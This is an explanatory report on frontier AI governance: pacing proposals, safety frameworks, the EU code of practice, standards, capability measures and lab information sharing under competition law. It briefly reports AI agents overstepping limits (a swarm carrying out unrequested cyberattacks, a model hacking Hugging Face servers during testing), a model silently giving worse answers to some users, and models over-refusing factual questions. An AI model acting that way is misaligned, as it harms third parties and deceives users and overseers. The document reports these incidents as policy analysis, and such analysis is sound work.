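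The factors also affect each other. A company that shows it is likely to cooperate gives others a reason to cooperate, but visible distrust spreads just as easily. Close competition makes cooperation harder, because doing slightly less safety work could then decide who leads. OpenAI tried to deal with this in 2018 by promising to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that came close to building human-level AI before OpenAI did.

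### Restraint in 2026

If this theory is roughly right, we would expect companies to be willing to say that they want a slower race, but to do little about it alone. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race in which three labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If all three followed a common rule on how much computing goes into capability research, this would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 4%.

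The 75% is an assumption taken from someone else's scenario, so these figures are not forecasts and are more useful for comparing policies. When one lab slows down alone, its rivals slow only partly, so much of the benefit is lost. Making every lab spend a quarter of its computing on safety, without a common rule on speed, only reduces the chance of catastrophe to 54%. Gan concludes that the White House accord would not slow the race, because it requires audits but sets no limit on speed.

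In late July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier developers signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development (quoted in Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *How to pace the US frontier*).

Anthropic's chief executive followed in September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that AI was now speeding up AI research itself, and that safety work needed time to keep up. He also cited an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. He proposed three steps:

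- Developers give outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. Anthropic committed itself to this without waiting for the others.
- Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government support where coordination would be "legally challenging".
- Democratic governments try to reach agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic acted alone on access, but left limits on speed to be agreed with its rivals. Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favourably to Amodei's proposal to slow the race. Karpf objects to letting the industry police itself, and notes that Anthropic was winning when Amodei made the proposal. A leader does have less to lose from a slowdown that applies to everyone, but this doesn't make the proposal wrong.

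Anthropic then took two steps on its own to slow development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced in November that the company had delayed pretraining (the first and longest stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The delay was mainly to give it time to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it behaves as intended) and the security of its weights. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making AI more capable.

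The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, estimated that the training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. The effect is small because the company's other research continues. Lifland (2026) gives this estimate in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* and adds that it is probably slightly too low.

The 14-day wait could matter more. If Anthropic kept to it throughout the period of rapid progress, the AI Futures Project expects it would delay the full automation of AI research by about 2 weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 4 weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, put the delay to superintelligence at 37 days, but they used the project's model, so their estimate is hardly independent confirmation. They also found that a 60-day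 wait, the low end of Amodei's proposals for legislation, would delay superintelligence by about four months, whereas Amodei wrote in his September essay about what the industry could do with "an extra year or two".

These estimates measure lost time, which was only part of the purpose. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its weights much harder to steal, the delay will have been worth more than 2 or 3 days. The mathematician Olle Häggström is more critical in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), where he compares the 14-day wait to slowing a car from 90 km/h to 85 in thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

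Outsiders also can't easily tell how much restraint there was. One commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, asked whether Anthropic had just finished one round of pretraining and would have moved its computers to other work anyway. Another replied that a whistleblower would probably expose a fake pause. Evaluators inside the company could settle such questions, so Anthropic's commitment on access may be more valuable than either delay.

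This behaviour fits the theory fairly well, but it comes from one company over a few months. The single-round game wrongly predicts no restraint at all. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic evidently considered that much acceptable, but Amodei still rejects stopping.

### Safety policies that depend on rivals

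The clauses about competitors in Anthropic's and OpenAI's safety frameworks are based on the same reasoning. The evidence for other developers is weaker, because the claim that all their frameworks contain such an exception comes from a single reviewer for the AI Safety Index.

A clause of this kind usually relies on the difference between absolute risk, which is the total danger a model poses, and marginal risk, which is the danger it adds to that from existing models. If a rival has released a model that can help make a biological weapon, a second model with the same ability may add little risk. But if every developer reasons like this, the least careful company sets the safety standard for all of them.

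Anthropic's revised policy addresses part of the problem. According to the commentary *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the company is to publish a report on overall risk every three to six months, including cases where its models pose absolute risk but add little marginal risk. That should at least keep people from overlooking a dangerous situation because the marginal risk is low.

Clauses about rivals can be compatible with cooperation. "We will be careful as long as you are" is the strategy that sustained cooperation in the repeated game. It works there because both companies can see what the other did and know what counts as cutting corners. A company that decides for itself whether its rivals have become careless can get this wrong, either by mistake or because it benefits from that conclusion. A common standard and an outside check would make the same clause much safer.

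### When competition rewards safety

Plenty of industries race to bring products to market without abandoning safety. Askell and colleagues take pharmaceuticals as an example, and think the likeliest explanation is that regulation, liability and customers make drug companies pay for their failures. Competition can then favour the careful company:

- Customers may pay more for a product they trust, or refuse to buy one they don't.
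- Insurers can charge careless companies more, or decline to cover them.
- A good reputation helps a company to win contracts and recruit staff.

Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top" and says he has seen it in recruitment. When people chose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asked them to tell the companies they had turned down. After a few did, he writes, those companies almost always became much more interested in the practice. He says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

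This account comes from an interested party, but the mechanism is plausible because developers compete hard for researchers. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that the mechanism exists but sees two problems. Candidates may praise a practice to look like a good fit for Anthropic, which would make the practice seem more important to recruits than it is. Anthropic also has to stay near the front to lead by example, which pushes others to develop faster.

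Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the training delay, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). This is weak evidence that investors reward restraint, because the report gives no reason for the rise and the shares had been trading for less than two weeks.

Customers can also push the other way. In June 2026 users objected when Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 silently gave worse answers to people seeking help training frontier models. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, the company quickly gave in and began openly switching those users to a less capable model. The pressure made Anthropic more honest about the restriction, but some critics disliked the restriction itself because it hindered testing of the model and public-interest research.

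Market pressure works best on harms that buyers can see and that affect them. A business will notice if a model keeps deleting its files, but it can't easily judge whether the model would help a stranger make a virus, and most of the victims would not be the developer's customers. Insurance is also limited, because a major disaster could cause more damage than any insurer could pay for. Amodei wants regulation in addition to liability, and Mowshowitz, who disagrees with him about much else, agrees that liability is not enough on its own.

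## How shared safety and ethics standards are written

Most shared safety rules for frontier AI began as one company's policy. Other developers adapted that policy, governments and industry bodies wrote down what the versions had in common, and lawmakers then based legal duties on those common elements. The rule that a developer should test a model for dangerous capabilities before release has gone through all of these stages.

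### One norm, from company policy to law

Anthropic published the first detailed version in September 2023, in its Responsible Scaling Policy. The company promised to test its models for specific dangers, such as substantial help with making biological weapons. It would repeat the tests every three months and whenever effective compute (the computing used in training, adjusted for better training methods) had grown fourfold. It also promised to pause if a model crossed a threshold before its safeguards were ready. The policy was fairly precise, but it covered only one company, which could rewrite it at any time.

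Other developers chose different intervals. OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, called for tests each time effective compute doubled. Google DeepMind's, from May 2024, aimed for tests at every sixfold increase. Over a 64-fold increase in effective compute, these intervals would mean six tests for OpenAI, three for Anthropic and two for Google DeepMind, not counting any tests at fixed dates.

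The Seoul commitments of May 2024 extended the norm to 16 companies in several countries and tied the tests to thresholds. The companies promised to assess risks before deploying a model and, "as appropriate", before and during training. The commitments dropped the fixed intervals and the named threats, leaving each company to decide which severe risks to look for.

The Frontier Model Forum has since worked on testing methods. Its earliest brief, from October 2023, explains what red-teaming is. In December 2024 it published two taxonomies of safety tests, one specifically for biology, and in 2025 it published a technical report on assessing frontier capabilities. A brief from July 2026 covers testing in several languages, because a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in another language. Shared terms make it easier to tell whether a company that "tested for biological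 risk" used a list of questions or a laboratory trial with people. But the Forum can't make anyone run a test, and its members are describing methods that at least some of them already use.

The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, is much more specific about how to test. Signatories that develop the most capable models must give qualified evaluators enough time (20 working days is the guide for most tests) and must try to get as much out of a model as a determined attacker would. They must also bring in outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone suitable. The results go to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The public may see less than under a voluntary framework, since developers have to publish only summaries, and only where this helps to assess or reduce the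 risk.

California's 2025 law made a company's own safety policy enforceable. A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework, follow it, and release a summary of its risk assessments with each new frontier model. The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. Neither the law nor the EU code specifies which tests to run or what result is too dangerous. Developers also have a reason to write vaguer frameworks, because they must follow what they write.

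### What safety frameworks contain

Most frameworks have roughly the same parts:

- Threats covered. Biological and chemical weapons and cyberattacks are in nearly all of them, and the leading developers also cover AI that automates AI research. Beyond that they differ. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in April 2025, whereas Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation that September.
- Capability thresholds. These usually compare what someone could do with the model and without it.
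- Tests. They range from multiple-choice questions to trials in which some novices attempt a task with the model's help and others without. The testers also need to draw out the model's full ability, for example by giving it tools and using a version that doesn't refuse. Otherwise a low score may only mean that they didn't try very hard.
- Safeguards. Examples are filters on questions and answers, and checks on who is using the model. Anthropic first applied its stricter set to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, because it couldn't rule out that the model had crossed its threshold for help with weapons. OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT agent two months later.
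- Security of model weights. Google DeepMind pairs its thresholds with a scale from RAND, a research organisation. Level 1 should stop amateurs, and level 5 should stop the best-equipped states.
- Conditions for stopping. These say when the company would halt a release or the development of a model, and they are the part that several leading developers have since weakened.

### The same danger in three frameworks

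Frameworks with the same parts can still be hard to compare. Take the danger that AI will speed up AI research faster than anyone can make the results safe. In their 2025 frameworks, three developers defined the first threshold for it like this:

| Developer | The model reaches the threshold if | Point of comparison |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | The same researchers in 2024 |
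| Google DeepMind | AI progress speeds up substantially through its use | Historical rates of progress |
| Anthropic | it can fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher who works remotely | A human employee |

A model that writes and corrects nearly all of a company's code but is bad at choosing experiments would probably cross OpenAI's threshold. It wouldn't cross Anthropic's, because someone would still have to choose the experiments. Whether it crossed Google DeepMind's would depend on what was limiting research. If researchers were mostly waiting for computing time, faster coding might hardly speed up progress.

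The tests don't settle the matter either. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, most of its automated tests for this threshold had become too easy for the model to be informative, so the company relied largely on a survey of its own staff. The staff may well have judged correctly, but an outsider can't repeat the survey on a rival's model. Anthropic also rewrote its policy that month.

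### The EU's code of practice

The code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with "systemic risk", and the AI Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations has it. Nine of the code's 13 independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, led the work on this chapter. They published successive drafts for comment, but didn't need everyone's agreement.

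A company that signs the chapter promises to write a safety framework and to assess four risks in particular:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- cyberattacks
- loss of control over the model
- harmful manipulation of people

The company defines tiers for each risk, usually by what the model can do, and at least one tier must be higher than the model has reached. It decides which tiers are acceptable and explains why. It must also protect the model's weights, report serious incidents and make named parts of the organisation responsible for each risk.

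The code goes well beyond the Act in places. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, find that the Act gives relatively little attention to malicious misuse of AI agents, whereas the code requires extensive measures against it. They also worry that the discretion left to developers could weaken the constraints on agents. The tiers leave this kind of discretion, since two companies could follow the chapter faithfully and still accept quite different levels of danger.

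More than two dozen companies had signed the code by early August 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. No major Chinese developer was on the first list. Meta refused to sign, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Some of the code's details do go beyond the Act, which requires developers to evaluate their models, for instance, but doesn't expressly require them to use outside evaluators.

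A company has the same duties under the Act whether or not it signs the code. Signatories can use the code to show that they comply, and the Commission said it would focus on whether they were following it. A company that doesn't sign has to show compliance by some other adequate means and can expect more questions. xAI is in that position on transparency and copyright.

The code may also explain a gap in the record on the Seoul commitments. Mistral had published no safety framework by June 2026, but it signed the code in 2025. If any of its models come under the chapter, it should have given the AI Office an unpublished framework.

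### Formal standards

Formal standards come from bodies that do the same for electrical plugs and medical devices. Three sets of them matter most for AI.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. It requires a company to set a policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and the effects on people, and keep correcting problems. An accredited outside body can certify that the company does this, and Anthropic obtained a certificate in January 2025. A certificate is evidence that a company has an orderly way of deciding how much risk to take, but the standard sets no threshold for dangerous capabilities, so the company could still decide to take large risks.

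The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. It groups the work of managing AI risk under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. The framework is voluntary and offers no certificate, so companies mostly use it as a checklist and a common vocabulary. NIST has also worked on more specific documents, including guidance on the misuse of powerful models and a standard for testing AI. The Frontier Model Forum commented on the guidance in September 2024 and on an outline of the testing standard a year later.

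The EU's harmonised standards have more legal weight. If a company follows one that the Commission has accepted, the law presumes that the company meets the matching duties. They are written as follows:

1. The Commission asks the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for a standard.
2. National standards bodies send experts to a joint committee. Many of the experts work for companies, and few are paid for the drafting.
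3. The experts revise the text until they reach consensus. This doesn't mean that everyone agrees, only that no important group still firmly opposes a substantial point.
4. The national bodies collect comments from the public and vote, and the committee answers the comments.
5. After a final vote, the standards bodies publish the text. The Commission checks it against the law and lists it in the EU's Official Journal.

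When a standard is written by consensus, the people who must apply it have already found many of its mistakes and can hardly object later that they weren't consulted. But consensus also lets any well-organised group delay the standard. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that industry's involvement in writing standards could weaken the constraints on AI agents, and companies can usually spare more experts for this work than charities can.

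The standards for the AI Act were due in April 2025, but the first draft did not open for public comment until that October. One reason is that the Commission requested them in May 2023, a year before the Act was final, so the experts were working from a law that was still changing. The subject was also new to them. Product standards traditionally deal with physical dangers such as fire, but these also had to protect rights such as freedom from discrimination. The committee could not simply adopt ISO/IEC 42001, because that standard starts from an organisation's own objectives rather than the risks to people outside it.

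In October 2025 the standards bodies tried to catch up by having small groups finish the most delayed drafts and by allowing publication without the final vote. This could help, since a small group of experts with the power to decide finished the code of practice in about ten months. However, it also gives critics fewer chances to object.

Because the standards were late, the Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, education and policing, were postponed. They were due to apply from August 2026, and from August 2027 for AI built into products like medical devices. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the new dates are 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Without the standards, companies would have faced broad duties with little guidance on how to meet them. But the postponement sets an awkward precedent, because the companies that benefit from it also help to write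 the standards. The duties for frontier models were not postponed.

### Ethics standards

The postponed duties largely concern ethical matters such as biased data and human oversight of decisions about people. Unlike frontier developers' safety frameworks, ethics standards usually apply to a particular use of AI, such as choosing job applicants, and they often require more of the organisation using the system than of the company that trained the model.

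Some ethics requirements are easy to check. Since 1978, US federal agencies have used the "four-fifths rule" as a sign of possible discrimination in hiring. Suppose an employer's software selects 50 of 100 male applicants and 35 of 100 female ones. The women's rate divided by the men's is 0.35/0.50 = 0.7, which is below four-fifths (0.8), so the employer should expect to explain the difference. Since 2023, New York City has required employers that use automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor calculate such ratios each year, and to publish them. The city set no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.7 and keep using the tool.

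The ratio is so simple that it can miss some kinds of bias. A tool could select men and women at the same rate while rejecting the best-qualified women. Other standards therefore focus on the development process. Under IEEE 7003, a standard from an international association of engineers, developers record who a system could treat unfairly and what they did about it. This approach suits a wider range of systems, but an auditor can confirm only that the developers considered bias, not how much of it remains.

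### From a principle to a testable clause

The Dumfries House Principles of 4 December 2026 are even further from a checkable requirement. King Charles III brought leaders of AI companies together at a Scottish country house in September, and the Ditchley Foundation, a British foundation that runs discussions on international affairs, then developed the text with them in confidential talks. The foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) lists Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon among the participants and states that the aim is not to prescribe a regulatory system.

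Thesis9's *Are the King’s ‘Machina Carta’ AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) lists all ten principles, including "Prudence at the frontier is common sense" and "AI should be safe, honest, and transparent by design". It's hard to imagine a company disagreeing with these two, or an auditor finding that a company had broken them. KBY Technologies' *Dumfries House Principles* points out that almost any product could meet the second of these, because nobody has defined a test for it.

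It is unclear who has agreed to these standards. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* follows the BBC in calling the companies signatories. KBY Technologies cites another report that no company formally signed and that royal sources spoke only of "voluntary support". The Ditchley Foundation describes contributors but lists no signatories, which fits the second account better.

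Principles like these do have some use. Thesis9 argues that campaigners and journalists can quote them when a company does the opposite. The principles also come with more specific "practical implications". One of these, under "Human accountability must hold where stakes are ultimate", is that anyone facing a very serious decision in which AI played a part, such as one about their health or education, should have a human to appeal to.

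Even this leaves open which decisions count, how quickly someone must hear the appeal, and whether that person can change anything. A testable version might read:

1. An organisation that uses AI in refusing someone medical treatment, a school place or bail must tell that person so within two working days, and explain how to appeal.
2. Someone who took no part in the decision, and who has the authority to reverse it, must decide the appeal within ten working days and give written reasons.
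3. Each year the organisation must publish the number of appeals, the median time taken and the share that succeeded.
4. An outside auditor must check 50 appeals a year, chosen at random, or all of them if there are fewer. The organisation fails if more than two broke the second rule.

Nearly every number here is debatable. Ten working days is far too long for someone who needs urgent surgery, and a court might object to any audit of its decisions. The principle could win wide support partly because it avoided these arguments.

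The clause also applies mainly to hospitals, schools and courts, so the AI companies that helped write the principle would have little to do. An organisation could also comply without taking appeals seriously. If a hospital rejected all 400 of its appeals, its system might be excellent, or its reviewers might be approving whatever the AI suggested. An inspector could at least use the published figures to decide where to look.

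### The dispute over a common yardstick

A shared limit on AI development needs a shared way to measure how capable a model is. Laws use the amount of computing in training as that measure. In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should instead compare their models by perplexity and use it to inform shared safety standards.

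Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage it hasn't seen before and, at each point, gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. If p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then

loss = the average of −ln(p), and perplexity = e^loss.

A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2 and a loss of about 0.69. Lower is better for both. Pachocki's figures are for pretrained models, before the later stages of training.

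*OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (The Rupture Brief, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models had a loss of about 0.99 on the company's unpublished code at GPT-3.5, and began to solve open mathematical problems at a loss of about 0.76. Assuming natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, in a passage quoted in Davidmanheim's *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026).

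Pachocki argues that surprising new capabilities come mainly from better prediction, so perplexity can be an early sign of them even when nobody knows what to test for. He proposes "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would promise not to cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. One possible milestone is finding a replacement for today's method of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble.

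A week later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argued more broadly for limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would evolve, and developers could pass each one by demonstrating sufficient safeguards. The Canadian education researcher Stephen Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title, called this a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That seems too harsh, because a limit that requires a real safety advance could delay developers for years. But this depends on the milestone developers must reach, and OpenAI has so far given only an example of one.

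Perplexity has an advantage over computing thresholds. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, calls it a good candidate for one measure among several, and quotes a METR employee who says that much of the recent acceleration comes from using computing more efficiently. A company that trained the same model with a tenth of the computing could fall below a computing threshold, but the model's perplexity would not change.

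Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's loss curve, but had several objections to using loss as a limit.

The most important problem with limiting loss is that loss doesn't reflect what a model learns after pretraining. Pretraining is followed by reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for good results on tasks such as programming and scientific problems. The Rupture Brief gives Kaplan's example of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, which have almost the same loss (about 0.904) but score 127 and 142.5 on a capability index that Anthropic uses. A limit on loss alone would not have distinguished between them. Kaplan also expects that such a limit would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks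 may be more dangerous.

He also thinks the measure is easy to game. Unlike with most tests, a company would want a worse score, to stay clear of the limit. It could, for example, pick test text that is harder to predict, or stop pretraining just short of the limit and make up the difference later.

Comparing companies is difficult even if they are all honest, because each measures loss on its own code and divides text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a line of code equally well, with a total loss of 6. A company that splits the line into eight tokens reports a loss of 0.75 per token, and one that splits it into ten reports 0.60. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so its models would look closer to a fixed limit than they are. Measuring loss per character would remove this distortion, but the companies would still need to use the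 same text.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes different measurements: how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its agents, and how it divides its computing power. These are closer to what Kaplan most wants to prevent, AI improving itself without human oversight, but they are harder to define. For example, if an AI system writes the code for an experiment that a person thought of, two companies could easily disagree about how much of the research the AI did.

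Both approaches need someone outside the company to check the figures. Anthropic has promised to admit outside evaluators and wants them to monitor these measurements. OpenAI's two essays name no outside verifier, according to The Rupture Brief. An independent body could keep a secret collection of text, measure the per-character loss of every developer's models on it, and test the finished models separately to detect the effects of reinforcement learning. Developers would then have to let that body run their unreleased models.

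## How developers share safety information, and what competition law allows

A prompt that tricks one company's model into helping with a weapon often works on its rivals' models too, so developers have reason to warn each other. Six large American developers have had a formal agreement to do so since March 2025. Competition law makes it hard for developers to cooperate much further, because some agreements that might make AI safer closely resemble cartel agreements.

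### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The Forum spent about a year working out with its members' experts and lawyers what competitors could safely tell each other. All the members then signed, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The rules work roughly like this:

1. A member that discovers a danger decides whether to share it. Nothing obliges it to.
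2. The information has to fall into one of three categories:
   - vulnerabilities, which are flaws in a model or its safeguards, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training)
   - threats, which are attempts to break into frontier models or manipulate them, including who is behind an attempt and how it works
   - capabilities of concern, which are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make a biological weapon.
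3. Only other members receive it. Governments, academics and other developers get nothing under this agreement.
4. The recipients may use it only for nine kinds of safety work, which the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists.

Suppose Anthropic tells OpenAI about a kind of question that gets past its biology filters. OpenAI may try such questions on its own models, fix its filters and generate training data to close the gap, but it may not use what it has learned to make ChatGPT better at biology or to win over Anthropic's customers.

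Of the protections for secrets, that restriction is the main one that outsiders can examine. The Forum says it also has legal and technical systems for exchanging material confidentially, but it has published very few details of how they work, as the legal researcher Nicholas Felstead (2025) points out in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*. For example, it hasn't explained what happens to a member that misuses a rival's information.

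### What the members have exchanged

In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum reported on the first year of its information-sharing agreement in *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. It said members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data on "dual-use" prompts, questions that either a scientist or an attacker might ask. In May it added that the exchange had led to concrete improvements at member firms.

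Both accounts come from the Forum itself, and neither gives the number of items shared or an example of a flaw that one company fixed after a warning from another. Collections of jailbreaks do suggest that members are exchanging real technical material, but we can't tell how much they hold back.

One known gap concerns distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. In 2026 Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed information about Chinese developers doing this to their models on an industrial scale. A campaign that spreads its questions over three companies might look harmless to each of them, so comparing suspicious accounts would help. However, the Forum's director, Chris Meserole, testified that members had "to take a fairly conservative approach under antitrust law" even to discuss how to identify distillation, and had not discussed how to counter it (quoted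 in Tim Schnabel and Dan Crane, *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, Just Security). One likely reason for the caution is that countering distillation could mean jointly refusing certain customers, which a court might see as a boycott.

The Forum plans to try sharing information with frontier developers that aren't members, and later to set up channels with governments. It still described the exchange as limited to members in its May brief.

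### Sharing, reporting and responding

The May brief distinguishes information sharing from incident reporting and incident response. A 2026 incident, in which an OpenAI model hacked into the servers of the AI company Hugging Face during testing, helps show the difference.

| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | All the time, ideally before anything goes wrong | Within a set period after an incident | As soon as a company identifies an incident |
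| Who is involved | Developers, researchers and governments, in all directions | Usually a developer telling an authority | The developer's own teams, with outside help if needed |
| Purpose | Learning and prevention | Oversight | Containing the damage and recovering |
| In the Hugging Face case | Telling other developers how the model got out | Notifying a government body | Stopping the model and securing the servers |

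Sharing is normally voluntary, whereas reporting is usually a legal duty. The Forum takes no part in mandatory reporting, according to its slides for NIST's workshop *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), held two days after the Forum published the brief.

The Frontier Model Forum warns against rules that would make companies report something to a regulator once they share it with each other, since they would then share less. It also thinks the sharing of near misses should generally be voluntary. This seems sensible, but the Forum's members are the companies that would have to report. In US aviation, the FAA takes part in pooling safety data. If AI developers share their near misses only with each other, governments may not hear of a problem until it has caused an accident.

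### Members, money and grants

The Forum's members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Elon Musk's SpaceXAI is not a member, and neither is any start-up or Chinese developer. A warning shared through the Forum about a jailbreak that works on nearly every model would therefore reach only some of the companies that need it.

The Frontier Model Forum is a small organisation, with operating revenue of $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025, according to its annual report. By comparison, Bloomberg reported in July 2025 that Meta had hired one researcher from Apple with a pay package worth more than $200 million. The Forum's revenue understates the effort, because its members' staff provide much of the expertise.

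The AI Safety Fund, which pays for outside research, is a separate pot of about $12 million. The Forum's four founding members set it up in late 2023 with philanthropists such as Jaan Tallinn. It has made two main rounds of grants:

- a first round of $4 million to 12 recipients, for work on biological safety tests, other dangerous capabilities and deceptive behaviour by AI
- a second round of more than $5.2 million to 11 recipients in November 2025, for work on biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI agents and synthetic content.

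One grantee, Nemesys Insights, wrote about 1,000 prompts for testing whether models help with bacterial weapons. It planned to publish them only after a review of whether the prompts were dangerous. The Meridian Institute, which had been running the fund, announced in June 2025 that it was closing. The Forum then took over the fund and will spend the remaining money on narrow projects.

### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

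In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic went beyond sharing information and ran their internal safety tests on each other's released models. Both companies switched off some outer safeguards, such as filters, that would have interfered with the tests.

They published their results that August. Anthropic found that o3, an OpenAI model that reasons before answering, behaved about as well as Anthropic's own models or better, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with harmful requests. OpenAI found that the Claude models were good at following their developer's instructions when a user's instructions conflicted with them, but refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy. OpenAI's models answered more of those questions and got more of them wrong.

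These results are more useful as a list of problems than as a ranking, because each company designed its tests around its own models. A more serious limit is that neither company tested an unreleased model, so nothing they found could have delayed a launch. In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, Felstead (2026) suggests that the companies may have left out unreleased models because they feared attention from competition authorities. Another possible reason is that neither wanted a rival to see its next product.

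The companies called the exercise a pilot. Felstead's article, from March 2026, mentions no second round.

### What competition law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US competition statute, bans every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Read literally, that could cover almost any business contract, so courts ask whether the restraint is unreasonable. They mostly use one of two tests:

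- Some agreements are illegal per se, meaning that a court condemns them without asking whether they did any good. Fixing prices, dividing up customers and restricting output usually fall in this group.
- Courts judge most others under the rule of reason, which means weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

Section 1 covers only agreements, so a company that slows down by itself doesn't break it, even if its rivals notice and do the same.

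A price cartel is also a way out of a Prisoner's Dilemma. Two shops would both earn more by keeping prices high, but each gains by undercutting the other, and competition law is meant to keep them doing so. Developers that agree to slow down for safety also give up competing on something, though for a much better reason. Courts have been unwilling to accept safety as a reason for limiting competition. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price. The society argued that cheap engineering would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court held that a general claim that competition is dangerous is no defence. Schnabel and Crane warn in Just Security that public safety arguments do badly even under the rule of reason.

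The Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the states and private plaintiffs can sue, and private plaintiffs can claim three times their losses. Companies have two main ways to reduce the risk, but neither suits urgent work.

One option is to ask the Justice Department for a business review letter. The company describes what it plans to do, and the department replies with its view of how competition law applies. This often takes months, and the letter doesn't stop a private plaintiff from suing.

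The other is the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. Courts must apply the rule of reason to joint research that qualifies under the Act, and companies that have notified the authorities pay only actual damages if they lose. Organisations that develop standards get similar protection. The Act covers joint testing and exchanges of research, which would fit much of what safety teams want to do. But it excludes agreements to restrict output, and the notification process generally doesn't suit researchers who need to call a rival the same day without a formal contract.

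Until December 2024, companies could also consult general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which the Justice Department and the FTC had issued in 2000. The agencies then withdrew the guidelines as outdated and did not replace them.

EU law reaches similar results through different rules. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements that have the object or effect of restricting competition. It allows an exception if the agreement brings technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts competition no more than necessary and leaves real competition in place. A 2023 regulation automatically exempts many joint research agreements, but generally not those that limit output.

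### Three agreements compared

| Agreement | Likely test in a US court | What would make it riskier |
|---|---|---|
| Warning rivals about a flaw | Rule of reason | Discussing prices, release dates or product plans as well |
| Running the same minimum test | Rule of reason | Shutting out small rivals, or agreeing not to exceed the minimum |
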